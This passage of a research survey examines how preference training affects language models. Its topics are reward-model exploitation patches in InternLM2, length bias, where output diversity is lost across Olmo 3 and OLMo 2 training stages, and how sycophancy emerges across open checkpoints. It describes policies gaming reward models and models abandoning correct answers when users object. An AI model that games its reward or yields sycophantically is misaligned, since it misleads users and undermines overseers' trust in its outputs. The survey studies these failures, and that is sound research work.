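After each round, InternLM2's developers looked for patterns that earned the policy undeserved reward, rather than relying on ordinary labelling to catch them. They then paired answers from early in the round with later ones to expose each pattern, and added 20 to 100 such pairs to the reward model's training data. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, this was enough to prevent most of the exploitation. The account of the method doesn't name any exploit or give before-and-after rates.

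The reward model's training data had up to 2.4 million pairs, so a patch of 100 could be as little as one pair in 24,000. A patch that small could work if almost no other pairs are relevant to the exploit. In Hahm and colleagues' simulation, only a handful of pairs counted against the planted keyword, so a patch would have multiplied their number. A general preference for length would be much harder to patch, because nearly every pair contains one longer and one shorter answer, and 100 new pairs would be a tiny fraction of the relevant ones.

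Patches also differ from ordinary labels in that the developers apparently choose which behaviour counts as an exploit, so they can correct a trait that raters like if they notice it. They can easily spot a policy that suddenly ends every answer with the same phrase, but they may miss one that agrees with users slightly more often than it did last month.

Alongside the patches, professional annotators compared answers from the supervised model and from early and late RLHF checkpoints. Labelling was slow, and each round began with whatever labels were ready. A new reward model might therefore be trained without human judgements of the latest policy's answers.

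Newly collected labels can also repeat a mistake. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. More rounds with the same raters would produce more labels favoring such answers. Bai and colleagues concluded that once a model's errors become subtle enough, raters no longer penalize them properly. Sycophancy is likely to go unpenalized in the same way when raters share the user's mistake.

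Another failure came from the choices given to raters. At an earlier stage, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. In the tests for harmful behaviour, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data contained many replies to avoid but few good ones. Bai and colleagues partly solved this by using more helpfulness prompts during optimization. The later weekly rounds collected no new comparisons on harmful requests, so the new labels could not directly correct the habit.

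### Reports from 2025 and 2026

A limited search of open technical reports from 2025 and 2026 found none that gives length, diversity or sycophancy for each preference round, but two recent reports describe length within a single run.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a policy against a reward model that compares answers to the same prompt. Answers could grow rapidly longer during training. To counter this, NVIDIA added a bonus for answers shorter than the others in the group and a matching penalty for longer ones, so that the adjustments average zero. Only high-quality answers could receive an extra bonus for brevity, since a policy could otherwise earn it with short, useless ones. The method has no fixed target length, so answers to hard questions can stay longer than answers to easy ones.

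*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open training recipe that uses no new human labels. Its developers optimized the policy against a public reward model with a penalty proportional to length, and tracked average length during the run. They also examined three public preference datasets as possible sources of prompts. In one of them, Arena Human Preference, the preferred answers averaged 1,055 in length and the rejected answers 624.

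That is a gap of 69%, compared with about 5% in the Anthropic dialogue data that Park and colleagues studied. Part of the gap may reflect quality, because more capable chatbots may also write longer answers. Still, refreshing a reward model with labels like these would probably do little to counter a preference for length. Both recipes include penalties for length, which suggests that developers expect to control it themselves.

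### Missing comparisons

To find out whether new labels prevent compounding, a developer would need at least two series of rounds that start from the same model. One series would train on labels for each new policy's answers, and the other would train on the same number of labels for the first policy's answers. The developer would then test every policy on the same prompts. Bai and colleagues' equal-data experiment comes closest, but it compares two finished policies without measuring the rounds in between.

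Without such a comparison, the effect of the rounds is mixed up with the effects of other changes. Bai and colleagues think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, and they also changed training settings before the main run on the weekly data. Meta hired more annotators, made the prompts harder, and added PPO after V4. After noticing the problem with rhymes, it also changed which answers each policy learned from. Each of these decisions could have affected the length or diversity of the models' answers.

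Developers also choose what to keep and what to publish. At each round, Meta used its latest reward models to pick the best of several candidate policies, and InternLM2's developers released the checkpoints that did best on validation data. Rejected candidates may have had worse side effects. The report that disclosed the loss of rhyming also described its remedy. A flaw that nobody noticed or fixed is less likely to appear in a report.

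The largest gap in these reports is on sycophancy, because neither Bai and colleagues nor *Llama 2* gives a rate for it by round. Bai and colleagues tested honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and their larger models improved. But those models had been trained only on the comparisons collected before the weekly rounds began.

Outsiders could fill some of these gaps if developers released the policy from every round. Open projects such as Olmo 3 have released checkpoints from separate training stages, so researchers can at least test those for diversity and sycophancy.

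## Open checkpoints: where output diversity is lost

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the output diversity of Olmo 3 checkpoints stage by stage and found that most of the loss can happen before preference training begins.

### Thirteen checkpoints from one base model

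Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model and three lines of models trained from it.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They were then trained with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

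The Instruct models answer directly. Their supervised stage started from the Think line's supervised checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples that left out the reasoning and came from a wider range of sources. They then went through DPO and reinforcement learning too.

The six RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

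Only the DPO stages train on preference pairs. The figures for reinforcement learning therefore say little about reward models fitted to raters' choices.

The 15 test tasks ranged from summaries and school mathematics to stories and contested questions. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt. They compared only the final answers, leaving out the written reasoning.

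### Four measures of diversity

The main measure is embedding distance. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 if the embeddings point the same way and close to 1 if the answers are unrelated. The diversity score is the average distance over all 120 pairs.

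The Vendi score expresses the same information as an effective number of different answers. It starts from the table of cosines between all 16 answers, divided by 16, and takes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

If eight of the sixteen answers were identical, and the other eight were identical to each other but unrelated to the first eight, the Vendi score would be 2. With a 12:4 split it would be about 1.75, because the smaller group counts for less. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the main measure, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

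The third measure, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), counts the different words and short phrases in the 16 answers, relative to the number expected for that much text. The fourth uses a classifier that predicts whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 when the answers imply each other and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

### Losses by stage

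The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, essentially all of the loss in output diversity occurs during supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since a model that imitates only two teachers learns a narrow range of answers. A researcher who compared only the base and finished models might blame preference training instead.

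The Instruct line adds evidence that supervised training on broader data can reverse part of an earlier loss. Its supervised stage started from a model with 38% of the base model's diversity and raised that to 62%. On the median task, it recovered 40% of what the Think line's supervised stage had lost.

However, the recovery varied widely by task. Calculated from the scores for each task, it was 89% on TruthfulQA but only 12% on story writing and 13% on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics. On two tasks, diversity fell further. The broader data therefore helped least on some of the tasks where people most want variety.

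Some of the recovered variety also came from poor answers. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the supervised Instruct model's summaries were far more varied than the supervised Think model's. But GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, rated the Instruct model's summaries better than the reference summaries only 20% of the time, compared with 97% for the Think model's.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity, but on many tasks they hadn't improved much over the base model. They solved 50–61% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. In story writing, they won about half their comparisons with the base model. Reinforcement learning may have preserved diversity on these tasks largely because it changed the answers so little.

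### Why DPO removed more from one line

DPO lowered the Instruct line's diversity by 23 points and the Think line's by only 4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how much diversity each line had left before DPO. They argue that DPO strongly suppresses the less common answers of a policy that is still varied, but changes little in one that has already narrowed, because the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it usually writes.

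The amount of diversity left before DPO can't be the whole explanation, because DPO removed about 37% of what remained in the Instruct line but only about 11% in the Think line. The explanation also depends on the preference pairs resembling the policy's own answers, which they may not if other models wrote them. The two DPO datasets also differed, since the Instruct line's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Nobody has run the same DPO data on both supervised checkpoints, which would separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point.

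DPO doesn't always reduce diversity. In the Think line, it slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks. In the Instruct line, it raised diversity on GSM8K by 21% of the base score, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

The gains that accompanied the loss of diversity also varied by task. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, DPO cut the Instruct line's embedding distance from 0.223 to 0.075, while its win rate against the reference summaries rose from 20% to 95%. Most readers would accept that trade. On TruthfulQA, the distance fell from 0.327 to 0.158, but accuracy did not improve, going from 9.4% to 8.2%.

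### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones

A model's answers become less diverse when it stops making mistakes, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. To separate this useful loss of diversity from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues calculated embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones.

The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model on four of these tasks. IFEval tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, such as a required format. MBPP and HumanEval consist of short programming problems. The last column gives the fall in distance among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

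| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share of the loss also found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost diversity came from removing wrong programs. On IFEval, removing errors accounted for hardly any of the loss, because the base model's correct answers were almost as varied as its answers overall.

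Karouzos and colleagues' text gives somewhat different shares, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure conflicts with their table, which implies 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. They may have swapped the two shares, since the table leaves 38% for wrong answers in Instruct.

These shares are approximate because the distance among correct answers is defined only for prompts with at least two correct answers. The base model's figure therefore covers fewer and probably easier prompts. This matters most on HumanEval, where the base model was rarely correct.

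Voting improves accuracy less when a model's correct answers become less varied. In voting, the model generates several answers to a question and the most common one is used. With 16 answers, voting raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's score by only 0.4 points. The Think model was already much more accurate, which left less to gain, but its answers were also too alike for voting to help much. Among models with similar accuracy, those with more varied correct answers gained more from voting on the mathematics tasks.

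Outputs can also narrow to the wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, taking the majority answer lowered accuracy for every model, because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test.

### More varied words, fewer ideas

Diversity fell in story writing, where there is no correct answer to converge on. The base model's 16 stories had a Vendi score of 6.9, while those from both finished lines scored 2.6, so a user who asked a finished model for 16 stories would get the equivalent of two or three different ones. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

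The wording became more varied even as the content became more alike. In the Think line, the stories' EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while their embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Both can happen at once because a model can write sixteen stories about a lighthouse keeper finding an old letter and use different words in each.

Part of the rise in EAD may reflect less repetition within each story. EAD pools the text of all the stories, so a base model that keeps repeating a sentence gets a low score even if its stories have nothing in common. This means EAD does not reliably show whether the stories differ from one another. Self-BLEU, which Meta used for Llama 2, has the same weakness.

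Embedding distance has the reverse weakness, because it can miss disagreement. On PRISM, the finished Think and Instruct models had both lost 78% of their embedding distance, but according to the classifier, Think's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Instruct's answers agreed slightly more often than they contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different viewpoints or plain inconsistency, or which viewpoints had disappeared.

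They also tested whether the written reasoning makes the final answers more alike by having the Think models answer without it. They reported no recovery of diversity and concluded that training had built the narrowing into the models' weights. Their results support this on most tasks but not on summaries. When the finished Think model summarized Reddit posts without reasoning, its embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Its win rate against the reference summaries also fell from 38% to 12.5%, so much of the extra variety may have come from poor summaries.

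### What sampling at temperature 0.6 does to the comparison

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. The lower temperature makes the base model's outputs less varied, with an average embedding distance of 0.323 instead of 0.368 at the recommended settings. This difference is too small to explain the 62% loss in the Think line.

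But this check covers only the base model, and a low temperature affects a lopsided distribution more than an even one. Suppose training changes the split between two answers from 50:50 to 73:27, as in the first round of the earlier two-answer example. At temperature 1, the chance that two samples differ falls from 50% to 39%. At temperature 0.6, the even split stays even but the 73:27 split becomes 84:16, so the chance falls from 50% to 27%. The same training therefore seems to remove about 21% of the diversity at temperature 1 and 47% at 0.6.

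The percentages for each stage therefore apply to sampling at temperature 0.6. At temperature 1, the base model's outputs would be more diverse and the trained models' probably would be too, but Karouzos and colleagues don't report by how much. Two other studies sampled at temperature 1 and also found less diversity after training, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the low temperature.

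### The same stages in OLMo 2

In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) tested the four released stages of OLMo 2 7B, from the previous generation of the OLMo family. They drew ten answers to each prompt and had another language model, Qwen2.5-3B, read them in sequence. If the earlier answers make the last one easy to predict, the ten must have a lot in common.

The score is $C \times a_n$. The term $a_n$ is the reading model's surprisal on the last answer given the other answers, in bits per byte, averaged over 25 random orderings. Random characters would also have high surprisal, so $C$ reduces the score of implausible text. $C$ equals $2^{-h}$, where $h$ is the average surprisal per byte when the model is given each answer on its own.

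| Prompts | Base | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (150 prompts) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (39 prompts) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 76% of the total fall on the first set and 63% on the second. DPO accounts for most of the rest, and the change from reinforcement learning is very small. The ordering is the same in the Instruct line of Olmo 3, but the measures are too different to compare the percentages.

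The supervised stage's share of the diversity loss may be overestimated. The base model received each prompt as plain text, whereas the later checkpoints received it in a chat format, so the change between the base model and the supervised checkpoint reflects both training and formatting. Khoriaty and colleagues also generated at most 100 tokens per answer and cut the answers to each prompt to equal length, so a chat model's standard opening phrases could make up much of the text. Surprise also falls when each answer becomes more conventional, even if the answers are no more similar to each other.

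### The earlier finding on RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) had earlier found, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, that the reinforcement-learning stage itself greatly reduced output diversity. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by PPO against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries at temperature 1. The RLHF summaries varied much less than the supervised model's in wording and embedding distance, but a classifier for contradictions showed no meaningful difference.

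This result is compatible with the Olmo 3 findings. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with the supervised model, so they didn't measure any diversity lost in the supervised stage. Many different people wrote the summaries in their supervised data, and the resulting model's summaries scored close to the maximum on EAD. RLHF therefore started from a policy with very diverse outputs, as DPO did in the Instruct line.

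RLHF also reduced diversity across summaries of different posts, though by much less. Using the same reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model didn't reduce this diversity on the wording and embedding measures. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain the fall, and some of it must come from how reinforcement learning changes the policy.

When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, outputs for individual posts became even less diverse, and performance also fell. The loss of diversity was unexpected, because a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the varied supervised model. They didn't find out why either decline happened, so developers can't assume that a stronger penalty will preserve diversity.

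The finding may not extend to longer answers. In a first test on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the supervised and RLHF models, but they suspected that their diversity measures worked poorly on long texts.

### From stages to rounds

Olmo's developers ran each stage once, each with a different objective, and Kirk and colleagues studied a single round. These experiments therefore can't show whether diversity keeps falling when developers repeat preference training.

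If every round of DPO removed 37% of the remaining diversity, as the Instruct line's single round did, diversity would fall from 62% of the base model's to 39%, 25% and then 15% over three rounds. Each loss would be smaller than the last (about 23, 14 and 9 points), so the decline wouldn't count as compounding on this measure, even though most of the diversity would still disappear.

Developers who repeat supervised fine-tuning between rounds of preference training might recover some of the lost diversity. The diversity gain in the Instruct line came with examples from several outside sources. Supervised training on the policy's own highest-scoring answers, which makes up much of Llama 3's supervised stage, has no comparable source of new variety.

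Work on entropy shows how far variety can fall within one run. *ReCo* (2026) reports on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. A small mathematics model finished training with an entropy of 0.041 under ordinary GRPO and 0.164 under a modified version, although the two policies had moved similar distances in KL divergence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy and the variety of wording fell together during training, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Entropy also fell faster on prompts in the training domain than on others, so an average over many tasks, like the one for RL-Zero, can hide a large loss of diversity in one domain.

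*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) examines a model that learns repeatedly from its own outputs, without preference labels. Entropy rose in some steps and fell in others, but declined over the long run. Repeated training can therefore reduce output diversity even without preference judgments.

*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) provides the closest evidence on repeated preference training. It ran six rounds of DPO on Mistral 7B using mathematics problems. In each round, the latest policy wrote 10 or 50 solutions to every problem, and the researchers labelled the new solutions as preferred if the final answer was right and rejected if it was wrong. They used the last policy as the new anchor. Because the labels came from an answer key, there was no reward model to exploit and there were no human preferences to copy.

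In the standard version, diversity still declined throughout the six rounds, and more so with 50 solutions per problem than with 10. This fits the theoretical result that a policy can lose variety even when the rewards are correct. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10–12 points, usually peaking between the fourth and sixth rounds. The chance of finding at least one right answer among 50 attempts stayed about the same, which suggests that training mainly raised the probability of solutions the model could already produce. Qin and colleagues publish the round-by-round results only as curves, so it's hard to tell whether the losses in diversity grew or shrank from one round to the next.

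Qin and colleagues avoided this decline with two changes. They kept the solutions from all earlier rounds, and they discarded extreme outliers and chose training pairs that differed as much as possible. Diversity then held steady or rose over the rounds. With 50 solutions per problem, the embedding distance among correct GSM8K solutions at each version's best round was 0.152 with both changes and 0.106 for the standard version. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.2% and 71.8%. Keeping old solutions without choosing varied pairs raised the distance only to 0.118. On MATH, a harder set of problems, keeping old solutions alone slightly reduced diversity when the policy wrote only 10 solutions per problem.

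## Open checkpoints: where sycophancy appears

The DPO stage that narrowed Olmo 3 Instruct's answers also made the model quicker to abandon correct ones. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's sycophancy starts at that stage. The usual explanation is that raters like agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people and preference models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers, and Shapira and colleagues' amplification theorem starts from the same preference.

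Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) object in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers often repeat this explanation but rarely test it against earlier stages of training. Some older evidence also counts against this explanation. As Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to nor removed this tendency.

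Four papers from 2026 track sycophancy across open checkpoints. They compare training stages rather than repeated rounds of preference training, but they show how much sycophancy a single pass adds and how it can do so.

### Five tests on two models

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly. After the model answers, a user objects in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proves the answer wrong. None of these objections names another answer. The score is the share of second answers that are wrong. In a separate test, six other objections each name a specific wrong option.

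Yang and colleagues ran three existing tests. In SycEval, a user argues for a specific wrong answer to a maths or medical question, sometimes with an invented citation. In Perez and colleagues' opinion test, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which side the model takes, so a model with no bias would agree 50% of the time. ELEPHANT measures how often a model giving personal advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

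Both teams tested Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1. The table gives their results as percentages, with higher percentages meaning more sycophancy.

| Model and test | Base | Supervised | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, objection without an alternative | – | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Olmo 3, objection naming a wrong option | – | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Olmo 3, SycEval | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
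| Olmo 3, opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Olmo 3, ELEPHANT | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3, objection without an alternative | – | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Tülu 3, objection naming a wrong option | – | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Tülu 3, SycEval | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tülu 3, opinions | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3, ELEPHANT | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Blank and colleagues conclude that Olmo 3's sycophancy emerges mainly at DPO, while Yang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning and pretraining matter more. Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the tests. When the user objects without naming an answer, DPO more than doubles the rate at which Olmo 3 gives in. When the user names a wrong option, the model already gives in almost every time after supervised fine-tuning, so DPO can barely raise the rate. SycEval's rebuttals always name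 an answer.

The two teams agree on the direction of change. DPO raised Olmo 3's sycophancy score on all three of Yang and colleagues' tests, and both teams found that DPO made Tülu 3 retreat less often. One round of preference training can increase or reduce the same kind of sycophancy, depending on the recipe.

Yang and colleagues report that, across three models (the third is SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters) and three tests, the supervised checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On the opinion test, these ratios understate the importance of the later stages, because an unbiased model would score 50%. The supervised model's agreement above 50% was 83% of the DPO model's for Tülu 3 and 68% of the final model's for Olmo 3. Most of Olmo 3's later rise, though, came from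 reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which added 11.7 points.

The ELEPHANT average also leaves out large changes in both directions. For replies to Reddit users whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, it includes validation but not the other two measures. In these replies, DPO made Olmo 3 validate the user more often (88%, up from 74%) and avoid direct guidance more often (84%, up from 66%), but accept the user's premise less often (71%, down from 88%).

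Blank and colleagues' test has a different weakness. Six of the 11 objections tell the model to correct itself, try again or acknowledge a mistake. DPO is partly meant to teach instruction-following, so a model trained with it may change its answer more often because it follows these instructions better.

### How neutral preference pairs can teach a model to retreat

The Instruct line's DPO data had two main subsets, each with 125,000 pairs. In the first, called delta learning, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. For the second, GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from a pool of 23 open models. Starting from the supervised checkpoint, which retreated 12.5% of the time, Blank and colleagues trained one model on each subset. The delta-learning model retreated 38.1% of the time and the GPT-judged model 21.1%. (Their text gives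 35% for the delta-learning model, but their results table gives 38.1%.)

The data contain almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations with several turns, and a search found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. So the labels discouraged open agreement with false claims, but the model still learned to retreat.

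Blank and colleagues explain this by what DPO learns from a contrast between two writers. Suppose one model, $C$, writes every preferred answer and another, $R$, writes every rejected one. The DPO loss then rewards the policy for telling which of two answers $C$ wrote. The best way to tell is to compare how likely each writer is to produce each answer, so the implied reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)}$$

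The policy therefore moves towards answers that $C$ is *relatively* more likely to give, even if $C$ seldom gives them. On Blank and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B retreats 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20. If the policy carries this contrast over to conversations with objections, it can retreat more often than either teacher. But DPO fits the ratio only on the training prompts, so the formula doesn't guarantee this.

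In the most direct test, Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to train the policy to prefer the tiny model's answers, and its retreat rate fell to 0.6%. The original labels had raised the odds of retreat about fourfold, while the swapped labels cut them more than twentyfold with the same text. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers also seems to matter more than imitation of the preferred ones. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, while six other methods that learn from both kinds of answer raised it at least as much as the original DPO stage did.

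Developers couldn't fix the sycophancy by filtering out a few bad examples. Blank and colleagues scored each pair by how closely the difference between its answers matched the change in the model's internal activity after DPO. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy. The effect of random subsets grew with their size, from 14.3% with 10,000 delta-learning pairs to 33.0% with 100,000.

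### Is it sycophancy or capability that transfers?

Blank and colleagues trained more models with other pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' retreat rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But the larger teacher was usually also the more sycophantic one, so the students may have learned something else that comes with size.

The published table covers 16 teacher pairs, including the original and its reversal. In 14 of them, the student's sycophancy rate rose when the preferred answers came from the more sycophantic teacher and fell when they came from the less sycophantic one. The teachers' relative size also predicts the direction in 14 pairs. With Qwen3-14B preferred over Qwen3-4B, the student's rate nearly doubled to 24.5%, although the 14B model was slightly less sycophantic. The OLMo 2 teachers instead support the sycophancy explanation,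 because preferring the smaller but more sycophantic model raised the student's rate to 17.9%.

A model with a low retreat rate isn't necessarily sticking to the facts. Qwen3-0.6B almost never changed its answer when the user objected without offering an alternative, but it gave in 59% of the time when the user named a wrong option. The student trained on swapped labels showed the same pattern, with rates of 0.6% and 82%. These models may repeat their last answer unless the user supplies another one. A student with a more capable teacher may learn to reconsider when challenged, which is useful when its first answer was wrong.

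Tülu 3 makes this explanation more plausible. Its developers used GPT-judged pairs, and its retreat rate fell during DPO. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the answers with the two Qwen models and retrained it, the rate rose from 11.4% to 27.0% for objections that didn't offer another answer. But the same training lowered the rate from 71% to 60% for objections that named a wrong option, so the neutral pairs didn't make the model more willing to yield in general.

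### Looking for sycophancy in activations and training data

Yang and colleagues based their case against preference data partly on the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing text. They used 450 prompts in which a user states an opinion and the model must choose between two lettered options. For each prompt $p_i$, they recorded the activations $a$ at the letter that agrees with the user ($c_+$) and at the letter that disagrees ($c_-$), then averaged the differences:

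$$v = \frac{1}{450}\sum_{i=1}^{450}\left[a(p_i,c_+) - a(p_i,c_-)\right]$$

The result, $v$, is their sycophancy direction. To check that it affects behaviour, they added it to the activations while the models answered 20 new prompts, many of them from users seeking approval for bad ideas. A judge's sycophancy score, out of 100, rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. Olmo 3's score rose only from 27 to 28, but subtracting $v$ lowered it to 16. Very strong steering also made models answer "Agree" when siding with the user required "Disagree", so $v$ partly captures a tendency to say yes.

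Next, they scored the training data by how far each text's average activations $\bar a(x)$ point in this direction:

$$s(x) = (\bar a(x) - \mu)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the sampled training data for that model, so a text with average activations scores zero. Scores can be compared within each row of the table but not between rows.

| Model | Pretraining data | Supervised data | Preference data | Supervised examples seen per preference example |
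|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −0.069 | 0.025 | 0.025 | about 43 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −0.077 | 0.052 | 0.066 | about 17 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −0.034 | 0.014 | 0.001 | about 7 |

(For Tülu 3, Yang and colleagues used substitute pretraining data, because the original isn't public.)

Supervised and preference examples score about the same on average in two of the three models, and there are far more supervised examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model also come from supervised training. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's greatest exposure to sycophancy probably comes from its supervised data.

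However, exposure is a poor guide to what DPO teaches, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three models. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the retreat rate fell from 38.1% to 0.6%, even though the swap wouldn't change a score averaged over both answers.

The direction may also respond to style. The highest-scoring texts often describe named people and use words such as "pleased" and "glad", while the lowest-scoring ones are dry and factual. Yang and colleagues derived $v$ from prompts with personal biographies, which may be why texts about people score highly.

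Their behavioural results are stronger evidence that supervised training matters. On ELEPHANT, supervised training added 27 to 35 points in the three models, while preference training added at most 4. But other models wrote much of the supervised data, and those models had probably had preference training themselves, so supervised fine-tuning could pass on the preferences of another developer's raters. Yang and colleagues found that one Stanford set of human preference data scored lower than the data from both stages, but they treat this as a preliminary check.

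### What base models already do

A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs the model's confidence. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately. Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer, $x$ the option the user names, and $p_0$ and $p_s$ the model's probabilities without and with the user's claim. The "push" of the claim is

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}$$

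The first term is the starting lead of the model's own answer, and the answer can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as that lead. For example, a model with a lead of 1 can switch after a push of 2, but a model with a lead of 5 can't switch after a push of 4. Counting changed answers would make the second model look less sycophantic, even though the claim moved it twice as far.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each consisting of a base model and models trained from it. They first put a claim naming one of the answer options in the prompt, before the model had answered. Every base model shifted towards that option, and generally shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who usually gets such questions wrong. In ten comparisons of this kind, repeated across lineages and datasets, the base and released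 models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases.

Just mentioning that an option was on the list produced between half and all of the professor's effect, so much of this shift is not deference to anyone. Post-training made the starting leads about two to twenty times larger, so released models often changed fewer answers than their base models even though they were no less open to influence.

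The results were different in conversation, when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their answers, and almost always did when they had been most confident. Released models abandoned more than half of their least confident answers and 6–52% of their most confident ones. Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after DPO, as in Blank and colleagues' tests. OLMo 2 abandoned them more often after every stage.

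Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, seem to contradict this. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that the tendency to retreat under pressure usually exists before post-training. Their test uses 240 short moral stories. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and a user then states the opposite opinion, challenges the verdict or makes a neutral remark. They count only the changes that pressure causes beyond those that follow a neutral remark. This control is important because Olmo 3, at the end of its first pretraining stage, changed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

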